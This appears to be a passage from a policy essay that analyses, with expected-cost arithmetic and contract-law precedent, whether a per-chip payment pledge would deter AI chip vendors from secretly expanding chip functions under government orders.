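In the earlier example, a secret order demanded something the vendor could already do, so there was nothing to build (B = 0). The vendor would lose 10 by refusing (R). If it complied, it had a 0.2 chance of being discovered (d) and losing 30 in trust (T), an expected loss of only 6, so it complied. Adding a penalty P for discovered compliance raises that expected loss to 0.2 × (30 + P), so the vendor would refuse only if P exceeded 20.

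If one unit is $100 million, 20 units is $2 billion. A vendor that had sold 500,000 chips under the pledge would need to owe more than $4,000 per chip. The sample pledge sets the amount at $5,000 per chip, or 25 units in total, which raises the expected cost of complying to 11 units. Although $5,000 is a lot of money, an advanced AI chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

The payment matters less when discovery is more likely. The last column of the table covers the case where a court would enforce the payment only half the time.

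| Chance of discovery (d) | Payment needed if courts always enforce it | Payment needed if they enforce it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 70 | More than 140 |
| 0.2 | More than 20 | More than 40 |
| 0.25 | More than 10 | More than 20 |
| Above one third | None | None |

Raising d from 0.2 to 0.25 halves the payment, and above one third the loss of trust is enough without a payment. A vendor may therefore find it cheaper to pay for a good audit than to risk a huge liability. The pledge also has no time limit on claims, because an expansion that stays secret for two years may come out in the third, after a leak or a change of government.

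The payment can't do much when a government can severely punish refusal. If the vendor would lose 100 by refusing, it would comply even if it were sure to be found out, unless P exceeded 70. A chipmaker that faced the loss of all its export licences would treat the $5,000 per chip as a cost of staying in business, though its customers would at least get the money.

Those owed money if the pledge is broken would also have to resist being bought off. Schelling's house buyer could lose the benefit of his bet if the seller paid the third party to cancel it. A chipmaker with a few dominant customers might persuade them to waive their claims in return for early access to the next generation of chips. An independent trustee could make such private settlements harder by holding the money and paying every owner.

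### Why a court may excuse the vendor

If the government orders an expansion, the vendor obeys and a customer sues for the $5,000, the vendor will argue that it had no choice. Courts may accept that defence. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, can excuse a seller that fails to deliver as agreed because it complied in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. English courts have long taken a similar view when a contract requires an act that is illegal in the place where it must be performed. In *Ralli Brothers* (1920), a shipper had agreed to pay freight in Spain at a higher rate than Spanish law allowed, and the Court of Appeal refused to make it pay the excess.

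The reasoning is fair to both sides in an ordinary sale, where neither expected the government to interfere and the seller gains nothing from the interference. A pledge against expansion is different, because the possibility of a government order is the reason for the contract. American rules generally let the parties decide who bears that risk. The seventh clause therefore covers expansion "for any reason, including a government order", and requires the vendor to pay if the function expands rather than to guarantee that it never will. In effect, the vendor is selling insurance against expansion, and nothing forbids it from obeying the order and paying the claim.

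A judge could still refuse to enforce the clause. Courts in many common-law countries won't award a sum that exists only to punish a breach, and American courts look for a reasonable estimate of the customer's loss. The inequality instead measures how much the vendor must stand to lose before it refuses. A data-centre operator whose chips begin reporting how busy they are may struggle to show that this cost it $5,000 per chip. If its real loss is nearer $500, the most a court will comfortably enforce is a tenth of the pledged sum, which is too little to change the vendor's decision. The vendor could reduce this risk by presenting the sum as a partial refund, since a chip with unwanted functions is arguably worth less than the one the customer paid for.

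The government can also remove the vendor's liability. Australia grants immunity, and American surveillance law bars lawsuits against communications companies for giving help that a valid directive requires. A kill-switch statute could protect chipmakers in the same way. A trustee in another country might still release the money, but the vendor's home courts could order the vendor not to cooperate, and a secrecy order could prevent customers from proving that anything had changed. The physical audit then matters most, because an auditor outside the United States can test a chip without asking the vendor what orders it has received.
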